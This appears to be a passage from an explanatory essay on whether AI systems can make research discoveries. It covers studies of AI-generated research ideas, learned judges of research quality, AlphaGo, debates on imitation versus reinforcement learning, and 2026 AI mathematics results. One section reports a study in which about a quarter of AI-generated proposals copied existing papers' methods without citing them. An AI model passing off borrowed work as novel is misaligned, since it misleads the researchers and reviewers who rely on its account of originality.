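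Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested what the proposals were worth in practice. They randomly assigned 43 researchers either a human idea or an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

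| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up scoring lower. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. It is less certain that they ended up worse, because with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, none of the final differences is statistically significant. If each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate result, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but the reviews aren't independent because several reviewers assessed each project.

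Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, although the researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. More likely, the drop occurred because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and a fluent proposal can make success seem likely. An AI system had also picked the AI proposals from a large pool by comparing their text, which may have favoured ideas that seemed good in writing.

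### Ideas that somebody had already published

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume that AI-generated research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The reviewers in 2024 had no particular reason to consider plagiarism. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' code, four proposals those researchers had published as examples, and ten papers from an automated system called The AI Scientist.

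The experts found that seven documents matched the method of one or two existing papers step for step, and five more took a large part of their method from two or three papers. The earlier papers' authors confirmed all 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Another six claims remained unconfirmed, mostly because those authors couldn't be reached. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. The system that generated the proposals used a model to check each one for copying by comparing it with similar papers, but this normally removed only about 1% of proposals.

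A copied idea can easily score well on novelty if the reviewer hasn't read the original. Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for copying in AI-written documents, but didn't give them any human proposals to check for comparison. The experts might have flagged some of those too, since much ordinary research combines methods from two or three earlier papers. However, human researchers are expected to cite those papers, and the AI documents didn't cite the work they drew on.

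### Keeping close to the literature

If models mainly rework what they have read, they should do better on topics with a large literature. Zampa (2026) tested this in *Following the Crowd*, using economics papers that AI agents had written for a project at the University of Zurich. He measured how closely each paper's abstract resembled its 100 nearest neighbours among 1.7 million others. He then compared this similarity with the paper's Elo rating, which is based on its wins and losses against other papers, as judged by a language model.

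Among 928 AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in closeness was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point advantage raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Among the human papers, the same increase in closeness was associated with 11 more points (interval −34 to 56).

One would expect this if AI agents depend on familiar material, but the evidence is thin. There were only 41 human papers, and the difference between the two Elo effects was not statistically significant, though it was significant on a second scoring system. The judge might also prefer familiar topics. Closeness also doesn't explain much of the gap between people and AI agents in this contest, since the human papers were ahead by an average of 480 points.

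### Learning from journals' decisions

A model that proposes mostly ordinary ideas could still be useful if something could pick out the good ones. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to do this using records that every academic field has of which journals published which papers. They sorted journals into four tiers of prestige and reduced each paper to a short pitch containing its question and theory, without methods, results or names. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to predict the tier from the pitch, with a one-word expert verdict as the target output.

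The researchers trained models on 4,479 management papers and tested them on 120 pitches from papers published after June 2025, 30 from each of four tiers. They also asked 174 junior researchers and 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the same pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models, without fine-tuning | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
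| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model had only four billion parameters. The best model in each of the study's eight social sciences scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. They averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident.

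The comparison with the editors is less impressive than it looks. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of pitches labelled with the correct tier, so it had learned where Gong and colleagues set the boundaries between tiers. The editors had no such training, and they agreed much more about which pitches were stronger than about which tier each belonged in. Their majority vote also used only about three ratings per pitch and excluded 31 pitches on which they tied.

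The frontier models had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. When asked only to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score to 84.3%. The scores without fine-tuning suggest that the ordinary models could already detect much of what makes a management paper publishable, and that a good part of the gap on the four-tier test came from misplacing the boundaries between tiers.

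The labels are also only a proxy for quality. A journal's decision depends partly on methods and results, which the pitches left out. And a model can predict the journal from features that have little to do with merit, such as a topic that one prestigious journal favours. Gong and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that models without fine-tuning scored close to chance. But those models would do so even if such cues were plentiful, because they hadn't learned which cue went with which tier. When the researchers shortened the pitches, one small fine-tuned model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the larger GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The small model, at least, seems to have relied on details of presentation.

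### Learning from scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a different kind of judge. It gives each hypothesis a number for each quality, such as novelty, and training adjusts these numbers to match the scientists' preferences. If hypotheses A and B receive the numbers r_A and r_B, the model's probability that a scientist would rate A higher is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

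The probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal and 73% if A's is higher by 1. The researchers compared only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so they could use ratings from both harsh and generous scientists.

The trained judge had 14 billion parameters. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher in 69% of comparisons for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. The best publicly available model for predicting human preferences scored between 49% and 55%.

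For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better. The trained judge does slightly better, but it ranked short hypotheses rather than whole papers, so this doesn't show that it is more reliable than a reviewer. The ratings it predicts are also opinions about untested ideas, much like the ones that proved misleading in Si and colleagues' study, so even a judge that predicted them perfectly would predict only scientists' first impressions of an idea.

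### Choosing from thousands of ideas

A judge that is right only 69% of the time can still save a lot of work when good ideas are rare. If a model generates 10,000 ideas and 100 of them are excellent, someone who tests 100 at random will find one excellent idea on average.

Now suppose the judge gives every idea a score. The scores of excellent ideas and ordinary ideas each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the curve for excellent ideas lies higher by d times that spread. The chance that a random excellent idea outscores a random ordinary one is then

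$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If someone tests only the 100 ideas with the highest scores, the results are:

| How often the judge prefers the excellent idea | Excellent ideas among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 69% | 5 |
| 84% | 16 |
| 95% | 42 |

A team using the 69% judge would have to test about 20 ideas to find an excellent one, compared with 100 without it. Si and colleagues' participants needed 103 hours per idea, so at that rate the judge would save more than 8,000 hours of work. This makes it practical to use excellent ideas that a model produces only 1% of the time, although the judge adds no new ideas.

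This example makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that the judge is as good at recognising excellent ideas as it is at ordinary comparisons, but the published accuracies come from all kinds of pairs, and exceptional ideas may be harder to recognise than merely good ones. It also assumes that the 10,000 ideas differ, which matters because even a better judge can't select an idea that the model never proposes. For the 2024 study, Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and had about 200 left after removing near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 with the same system and had 138 left, so eight times as many attempts yielded only 45% more ideas.

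The judge's training target matters just as much. In Si and colleagues' study, an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related, and AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting afterward. Experimental outcomes would therefore be the ideal training data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the reasoning of that study, lists models that predict such outcomes as an open question. Collecting enough outcomes is difficult, since 43 took more than 4,000 hours of work and Gong and colleagues' management judge alone needed 4,479 labels. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report using their judges to choose ideas and then carrying out those ideas.

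### Why unfamiliar work may lose

A model trained to judge work by past acceptance decisions learns the preferences behind them, good and bad. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' documented bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The models were also trained only on published papers. Ideas that every journal rejected don't appear even in the lowest tier, so the models can't learn which rejections were mistakes.

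Selecting only the highest-scoring ideas can make such a bias much stronger. Suppose that important ideas are equally common among familiar and unfamiliar questions, but top-tier journals have published 20% of papers on familiar questions and only 5% of those on unfamiliar ones. From 900 familiar ideas and 100 unfamiliar ones, the journals would choose 180 and 5. A judge that had learned these rates perfectly, and had no other information about the ideas, would score every familiar idea at 20% and every unfamiliar one at 5%. The 185 highest-scoring ideas would then include no unfamiliar ones. Real scores would vary more within each group, so a few unfamiliar ideas might be selected, but the effect is like that of sampling at a low temperature.

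Scientists' ratings have a similar bias. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An increase in an idea's rated probability of being true raised their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as an equal increase in its rated novelty. A judge trained on willingness to adopt would therefore tend to recommend what a scientist was already doing. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so a user can decide how much weight to give novelty. A laboratory could reserve a tenth of its experiments for ideas rated high on novelty and low on probability, and accept that most will fail.

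Journals' standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a management model on papers from 2015 to 2020, it sorted 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. It put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because competition for places in the best journals had increased. Retraining can correct for higher standards, but it is harder to correct for changes in which questions researchers think matter. Researchers could test this by training a model only on decisions made before some date, then having it judge papers that leading journals rejected at the time but that researchers in the field later came to value.

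## Have AI discoveries come from imitation or from trial and error?

Testing a research idea can take a hundred hours, so researchers train models to predict the outcome. Researchers don't need such predictions for the board game Go, because the rules determine who won and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. This let DeepMind train Go programs both by imitation and by trial and error, and compare the results directly.

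### Go with and without human games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's training began with imitation, as a network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, much as fine-tuning teaches a language model to predict an expert's next word. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. During each game, it also searched ahead by trying out sequences of moves and estimating who would win.

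AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became famous because hardly any human would have played it. *Can an Imitation Machine Discover* (Kim, 2026) gives the estimated probability of a human playing it as about 1 in 10,000. A program that only sampled from human play would choose such a move about that often, and less often at a low temperature. AlphaGo chose it because its experience of self-play indicated that the move would help it win.

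A year later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

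The human games had still been useful. When DeepMind built the first AlphaGo, it tried both the imitation network and a stronger network trained by self-play to suggest moves for the search. The imitation network worked better, probably because human players as a group consider a wider range of good moves. So a weaker player can be a better source of ideas if a separate process can identify the good ones.

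### Sutton's missing step

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning researcher who contrasted language models with infants, thinks ordinary generative AI lacks this "something else". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep building on the ones that work. He says a generative model produces options but can't tell which of the new ones are good. It may produce a good new idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

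A worked example shows how much evaluation and retention can add. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model that gets each step right 10% of the time. He considers what happens if training raises that to 95%. Checking each step as the model goes along is another way to improve the odds:

| Method | Result |
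|---|---|
| Write whole solutions and check only the end | One success in 10²⁰ attempts |
| Check every step and keep the correct ones | One success in about 200 proposed steps |
| Train the model until each step is right 95% of the time | 36% of whole attempts succeed |

The step-by-step check helps this much without changing the model. FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, worked similarly. A language model proposed short programs, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt for the model to improve. Kim describes how this loop found better constructions than any previously known for the cap set problem, a puzzle about arranging points so that no three lie on a line. The model's weights stayed fixed, so all the trial and error took place outside it.

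FunSearch doesn't contradict Sutton's position. The Decoder notes that he is criticizing only models that don't evaluate their own output while running. He considers AlphaGo, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code capable of true discovery, because they can tell what worked from a win, a valid proof or a successful program run. He has a commercial interest in the argument. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company he cofounded to build agents that learn from their own experience.

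AlphaFold, another system on his list, doesn't fit his account as well. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins from examples that laboratories had already measured. This is supervised learning, but the right answers were measurements of nature, like the planetary positions in Tycho Brahe's journal. A model that does no trial and error itself can therefore still learn something no person knows, provided its examples record what happened in the world.

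### Can a model imitate learning itself?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines training a language-model-style network to imitate a second network that is learning to play the video game Breakout. The second network starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by changing its weights. After training on this whole process, the imitator has its own weights fixed. It may copy the learner's play at any stage it has seen, but to keep improving as the learner would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own. Byrnes doesn't think a practical network can do this.

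He thinks the same applies to imitating people. A language model might do a good impression of someone today, or of the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning itself well enough to continue it through the years needed to build a new field. He expects that a group of human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a century would emerge with entirely new sciences, but that a group of language models with fixed weights would not, however much text they could hold in context. He suggests putting a textbook for a radically new science into a model's prompt to test whether the model can criticise and extend it. His prediction is "absolutely not", though he reports no experiment.

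Several readers objected that models already have ways to keep learning. An agent can save its findings to a database and look them up later. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has published a method that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes replied that neither is the kind of learning he means, which builds new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones. He also said that if a program repeatedly retrained a model on the model's own findings, the learning would come from that program and not from imitation.

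That second reply makes his claim true almost by definition, since any system that kept learning would no longer count as a pure imitator. A more useful question is how far a model can get before its weights need to change. Byrnes accepts that fixed weights may be enough to match what people work out in a minute. Proofs from 2026 suggest they are also enough for a day's work on a serious open problem, though that is still far less than a career's work.

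### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Current language models are no longer trained only by imitation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies shifted from enlarging the first, imitative stage of training to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning after it. Byrnes argues that models still get most of their ability from imitation, partly because reinforcement learning gives them so little information. If a model writes a 10,000-token attempt at a maths problem, learns only whether the answer is right, and succeeds 10% of the time, it gets an average of 0.47 bits of information per attempt. A worked solution of the same length provides 10,000 bits even if each token supplies only one.

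Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In training runs of up to 72 hours, it built its own knowledge of these games and surpassed what players had accumulated over centuries. A language model first learns from what people have written, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. As support, Byrnes says that experts could follow one of the AI proofs of 2026 with concepts they already had. He considers this closer to learning a stranger's name than to the years of study a teenager needs to understand advanced number theory.

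One reader answered that the number of bits is a poor guide to their importance. A model learns an enormous number of facts from text, including trivial ones such as which pastry a Norwegian bakery is known for, while a general method for solving problems might take very few bits. Another pointed out that mathematical discoveries often consist of one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. If so, a small correction to a model trained to imitate a large body of text may be enough to produce a discovery. Byrnes replied that this is true of small advances, but that mathematicians took 200 years to build modern number theory, and he sees no sign of reinforcement learning doing anything similar in language models.

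Both sides can be right, because they are talking about discoveries of different sizes. Solving one open problem may take only a better choice among known methods, while founding a new field may take thousands of such advances, each building on the last. The 2026 results are evidence about solving individual problems.

The exchange also helps explain why companies don't simply fine-tune on better reasoning. Byrnes says they do this whenever another model already reasons well enough to copy, since copying is much cheaper. But "you can't push the SOTA that way" (state of the art), because someone must first have a better model. This isn't always true, since chess networks run at a low temperature have outperformed the human players whose games they learned from. For a company with the best model, the obvious source of better examples is human experts, but they rarely write down how they found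 their results. Another reader noted that writing a program to check an answer takes a person far less effort than writing out every step of a solution.

Reinforcement learning depends on feedback, which is scarce in many fields. A Go program gets an exact score at the end of every game, whereas a chemist may wait weeks for a result and a historian may never get one. Kim expects AI discoveries to come first in mathematics, programming and areas of physics that computers can simulate well, where results are easy to check.

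### Passing the teacher

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built three reasoning models from Meta's Llama models. NVIDIA first fine-tuned them to imitate reasoning traces from stronger "teacher" models, chiefly DeepSeek R1. It then trained the largest, with 253 billion parameters, by trial and error, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and science problems. NVIDIA says fine-tuning taught multi-step reasoning and reinforcement learning was crucial for surpassing the teacher. The finished model outperformed R1, and reinforcement learning substantially improved its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

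This comparison is useful because it follows one model through successive stages, but it doesn't use equal amounts of the two methods. Reinforcement learning came second and added more training. Longer fine-tuning might also have raised the score, at least in programming. When NVIDIA increased the number of programming examples from 25,000 to 736,000, results improved without levelling off. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, a thousand well-chosen examples did nearly as well as 59,000.

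The fine-tuning data also came from trial and error. NVIDIA had R1 attempt each maths problem 16 times and discarded the solutions that missed the expected answer. If R1 solved a type of problem on half its attempts, the student model would still be trained only on the successes. A student that learned these perfectly could beat R1's single attempts by imitation alone.

Experts discard failed attempts before they publish a proof or a novel, so a model fine-tuned on published work imitates the results of their trial and error. This helps it with problems like the ones the experts solved, but on a new problem it still needs a way to tell which of its own attempts to discard.

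NVIDIA's tests used questions with known answers, so they show that a student model outperformed its teacher, but not that it found anything new to the field.

### From anecdotes to open problems

In early 2025, sceptics could still argue that language models had never produced an insight of real use to researchers. People who disagreed had little evidence except anecdotes, such as one about a chemist who followed a model's suggestion to get past a difficult step in a synthesis. The sceptics replied that with enough users and suggestions, somebody was bound to get lucky. They also asked why models hadn't solved even the easy open problems in mathematics, where a proof has to be correct and can't just sound impressive.

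Models did solve some obscure Erdős problems over the following months, although in October 2025 OpenAI staff mistook existing solutions for new ones. Much more important results followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed, and said he had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed solutions to, or substantial progress on, long-standing problems.

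The amount of public information varies a good deal:

| Result in 2026 | How the AI found it | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model | An 18-page proof, which others later wrote out in 1.2 million lines of Lean |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 | Anyone can test the counterexample by calculation |
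| Ten results, August | OpenAI tried its Astra model on open problems | Lean proofs |
| Five Erdős problems, September | Epoch AI published its program, budgets and costs | Lean proofs and short explanations by a mathematician |
| More than 700 proofs, October | OpenAI used another unreleased model | Papers, many with Lean proofs |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. Even with Lean proofs, mathematicians have to check the formal statements and decide whether the results matter. OpenAI warned that the October results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

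Experts will need a long time to read the 722 manuscripts in the October release. The release's effect on the Erdős problems is easier to follow, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had listed difficult ones two months earlier.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To count failures as well as successes, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős index, picked 68 conjectures from its 652 open problems. He chose those he found most interesting and apparently difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

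Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, without internet access or human help. It got one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. No proof was known for any of the conjectures in August 2026, so a model couldn't have memorised one.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it solved three more:

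| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. Astra was evidently almost certain to succeed on two problems and had little or no chance on most of the rest. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to problem 126 also used three.

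In Problem 1, Astra disproved a conjecture by Erdős about sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 are such sets, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős began asking in 1931 how small the largest member can be. For a set of n numbers, repeated doubling gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

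The proof builds these sets from a sequence of matrices, and Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). It is less clear whether the proof contains an important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea. Still, they call AI solutions to three earlier Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed.

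The list has shrunk quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. The count includes solutions found without AI. For comparison, Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's whole site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years before. The early-2025 complaint is out of date for mathematics, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

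### What the results reveal about training

Trial and error played a part while Astra was working. During each attempt, it could write part of a proof, run it through Lean, read the errors and try again. It could also test ideas in Python. Sutton says pure generative AI lacks this kind of evaluation. Astra could also hand subtasks to copies of itself, and its successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours. It had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers too, but when other researchers gave models the same library for a different set of conjectures, the models' scores didn't change.

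It is much harder to say which part of the training made the attempts succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom compared five finished products, which may differ in size, original training text, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. Kim describes reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the standard way to train reasoning models, so it probably contributed. But none of these comparisons changes only the supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show how much expert examples contributed.

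Some of the results may not have needed new training. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI's August announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. If neither model had seen the published proof, both were already able to prove the result and nobody had asked them to. But the people who asked had an advantage over earlier users because they knew that the problem was worth trying and that such groups exist.

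That advantage points to finding problems, a part of research that these results hardly test. Mathematicians had posed the Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture decades before a model answered them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that generative AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for inventing a new explanation when there is little data, as Einstein did with general relativity. A proof checker can't help a model choose which lemmas are worth stating, because it only checks whether they are true.
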